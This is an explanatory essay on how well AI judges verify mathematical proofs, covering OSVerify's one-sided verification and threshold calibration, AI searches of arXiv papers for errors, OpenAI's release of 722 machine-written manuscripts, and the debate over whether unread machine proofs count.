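All three simpler methods accepted one invalid proof every time. The proof used the rule that a double cover of a space has twice the space's compactly supported Euler characteristic. This rule holds for finite spaces, but the proof applied it to infinite ones, where it can fail. Step-level verification required a proof or a source for the rule exactly as the proof used it. The simpler methods also rejected some valid proofs because of gaps that did not exist.

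Step-level verification rejected three valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. One proof assumed that a group was *linear*, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists in that area assume this, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The other two proofs inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix. Experts assume these entries are positive, but the stated conditions allowed some to be zero. The judge marked this as a flaw instead of leaving the step open, so the confirmation stage did not filter out every objection about conventions. When Sun supplied a reference solution and the problem's original conditions, the judge passed the proof about the linear group. A reference solution can therefore help by showing a judge which conventions apply.

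These results come from very few proofs. A judge that misses a quarter of all invalid proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. Judging one sentence at a time also graded 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, and the full procedure caught only one more invalid proof.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects the model had learned from public discussion of First Proof. If so, GPT-5.4 may have too, although Sun discarded runs whose logs showed that the judge had come across such material.

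### Limiting how many good proofs are lost

A judge that fails three of 11 valid proofs could discard an important discovery. In *one-sided verification*, which Nie and colleagues proposed in October 2026, the user first sets a limit on the false fail rate, such as 5%. The judge then rejects as many bad proofs as it can within that limit, and experts read the rest. This can save a lot of reading when good proofs are rare. If 3% of proofs are good and the judge rejects 5% of those, experts read about 22 proofs for each good one they find when the false pass rate is 62%, and about 11 when it is 30%.

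OSVerify separates finding errors from confirming them. A model looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter, always with the full text in view. A second stage then classifies each possible error 16 times as imaginary, minor or substantial. The proof's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any single error receives. If one error gets 15 such votes and five others get 3 each, the score is 15.

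This is a form of pessimistic verification in which the user chooses how many votes confirming a single error are enough to reject the proof.

The next table shows the share of bad proofs that GPT-OSS-120B rejected while rejecting at most 5% of good ones. For the last column, Nie and colleagues trained the second stage on examples of real and false objections.

| Proofs | 16 votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify after training |
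|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

They used a fairly weak model to simulate problems too hard for the judge to solve. Even after training, the model accepted almost four in ten bad research proofs. Increasing the votes on whole proofs from 16 to 64 made no difference on First Proof, so the improvement did not come from more votes alone.

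The same model was also more accurate at assessing specific objections than whole proofs. Its votes ranked a valid First Proof solution above an invalid one 68% of the time, and a substantial error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. The figures are not fully comparable, because people labelled the solutions while GPT-6 Astra labelled the errors.

### Setting the limit in advance

For the results above, Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they tested it, so the judge was guaranteed to stay within the 5% limit. In practice, a user has to choose the threshold before knowing which new proofs are good.

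They show how to do this with a separate set of valid proofs. The judge scores 100 correct Putnam solutions, and the user picks a threshold that gives 90% confidence that the actual false fail rate is within the limit.

For a 5% limit, the threshold may reject at most one of the 100 solutions. Allowing five rejections would be too lenient, because a judge whose true rate is above 5% could reject only five by luck. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the judge would reject two or fewer about 11.8% of the time and one or none about 3.7% of the time, and only the second probability is below 10%. For a 10% limit, the same reasoning allows five rejections.

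They then applied these thresholds to 50 good and 58 bad Putnam solutions to other problems.

| Limit | Method | Good proofs rejected | Bad proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting on the whole proof | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Voting on the whole proof | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

Voting was useless with a 5% limit. All 16 votes went against at least two of the 100 correct solutions, so the only way to stay within the limit was to pass every solution.

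This calibration is harder for research mathematics because the confidence level applies only to new proofs that resemble the calibration proofs, and experts have confirmed few machine-written research proofs. To show with 90% confidence that the judge rejects at most 5% of valid proofs, the user needs at least 45 valid proofs, even if the judge rejects none of them (0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%). The First Proof set has only 35 such proofs. Published proofs are far more plentiful, but people wrote most of them, and a judge may reject machine-written proofs at a different rate.

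Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its field. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after revision. It also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed it. In cases like these, a list of specific faults is more useful than a verdict of "invalid", which might lead a reader to discard a result that the author can repair.

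### Searching existing papers for errors

The same tools can check papers already posted or published. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large check in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog about AI and mathematics. He and his MathArena colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post work before peer review, and search for counterexamples.

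| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear, but the theorem is false as worded | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Gehrunger reports that each counterexample was verified before it was classified, but does not say whether people or models verified it. This matters most when distinguishing minor from major errors, which takes judgement.

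The 1.46% figure comes from only two papers, so the true rate for such papers could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is stronger evidence of a change because it involves many more papers.

Gehrunger thinks that some authors had probably run an AI check before posting and fixed what it found. In that case, errors have become rarer, but perhaps by less than the table suggests, because authors who used a similar model would have removed the errors that such models can find and left the ones they miss. He also raises the possibility that models have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from August and September acknowledged using AI. The two groups may also have covered different subjects. Experts could help separate these explanations by checking a random sample from each period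 without AI.

A search for counterexamples tests a theorem but not its proof, so it would find nothing wrong with argument (b), whose conclusion is true. The figures therefore don't show how many papers give an invalid proof of a true theorem.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes a smaller check that did look at proofs. He used AI on a few dozen published papers in his own areas of interest. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. One was his own 2023 paper, where a theorem's proof misdescribed some of the objects involved. His co-author had noticed the same problem months earlier, and the theorem still seems to be true. Some of the other mistakes were published theorems that have counterexamples.

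Castillo-Ramirez says that he can verify a specific objection, such as that a lemma fails for n = 2, in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He suggests that journals run an AI check on each submission and have referees examine any concrete objections. But he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, so a paper without objections still needs an ordinary review.

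Counting the errors a judge misses requires papers with known errors. Alexis Akira Toda tested models on four such papers, all published in economic theory, and Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the results. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance, though ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs. The test was in June 2026, and newer models may do better. The two results are also compatible, since a judge can be right whenever it reports an error and still miss most errors.

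### 722 manuscripts at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three failed because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used from it.

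When manuscripts depend on each other like this, it makes sense to start by checking the ones that others rely on. An expert who graded the two later papers separately might have accepted the borrowed construction as an established result.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the release four days after it appeared. By then, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The repaired proofs and the three withdrawals make up about 2% of the manuscripts, but few people could have read many of them closely in that time. Nie and colleagues' review of 11 preprints suggests that careful checking finds many more small mistakes, though they do not say whether those preprints came from this release.

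Computer-checkable proofs reduce the amount a grader has to read. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For these, a reader mainly needs to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Nobody had yet confirmed this for the release as a whole. For the remaining results, someone has to read the prose proof. If one person spent a week on each manuscript, 400 manuscripts would take almost eight years.

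No systematic check of all 722 manuscripts seems to have appeared by early December, so the low number of withdrawals is weak evidence about how many proofs are sound. Having experts grade a random sample of the manuscripts without Lean proofs would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### Does a proof count if nobody has read it?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think such checks miss the point. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise, simplify and reuse its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's release. They say that producing proofs now costs almost nothing but human attention is still limited, so posting hundreds of manuscripts at once leaves other mathematicians to find the valuable ones.

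Two of their objections are the familiar limits of formal proof. The formal statement may not match the intended one, and the checking software may have bugs. In the summer of 2026, for example, Lean accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers.

Their main objection would hold even if the checking were perfect. A mathematician who reads a proof may learn a method that solves other problems, while a computer's verdict gives only one bit of information. In their view, a machine proof that nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all."

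Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, such as a cube, illustrates why they value criticism. In the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2, but the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples and debate to reach a definition that excluded such shapes. An AI judge that had learned Euler's conventions might have accepted his proof without noticing the problem. Sun's judge objected to unstated conventions. This was a nuisance in that test but could be valuable when a convention hides a real exception.

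No direct reply to the November paper seems to have appeared, but other writers have responded to the underlying argument. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (August 2026) defends the 1979 paper by arguing that it never depended on mechanical checking being unreliable. On this reading, its central point was that mathematics becomes trustworthy through being read, which is impossible with an unreadable proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would lead. Mathematicians can decide together to trust a proof checker, just as they decide to trust a journal or a colleague.

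Mathematicians can settle whether machine proofs are unreadable by reading them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions deeply creative. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them to do many other things. Both wrote within days of the release, and Sauer's example covers only two of the 372 problems, but it shows that at least some of the manuscripts contain ideas a specialist can follow.

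Human reading is also less reliable than DeMillo and Lipton suggest. Castillo-Ramirez found mistakes in papers that had passed peer review. He adds that experts often know about such errors without anyone publishing a correction, so a newcomer who trusts the printed proof may not learn of them.

DeMillo and Lipton propose a test in which AI developers choose one important result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance does not show that a proof is correct. A good talk would show that somebody understands the main idea and can explain why it matters, which none of the AI checks measure. The audience would probably miss a sign error deep in a long calculation, so the proof would still need a line-by-line check.
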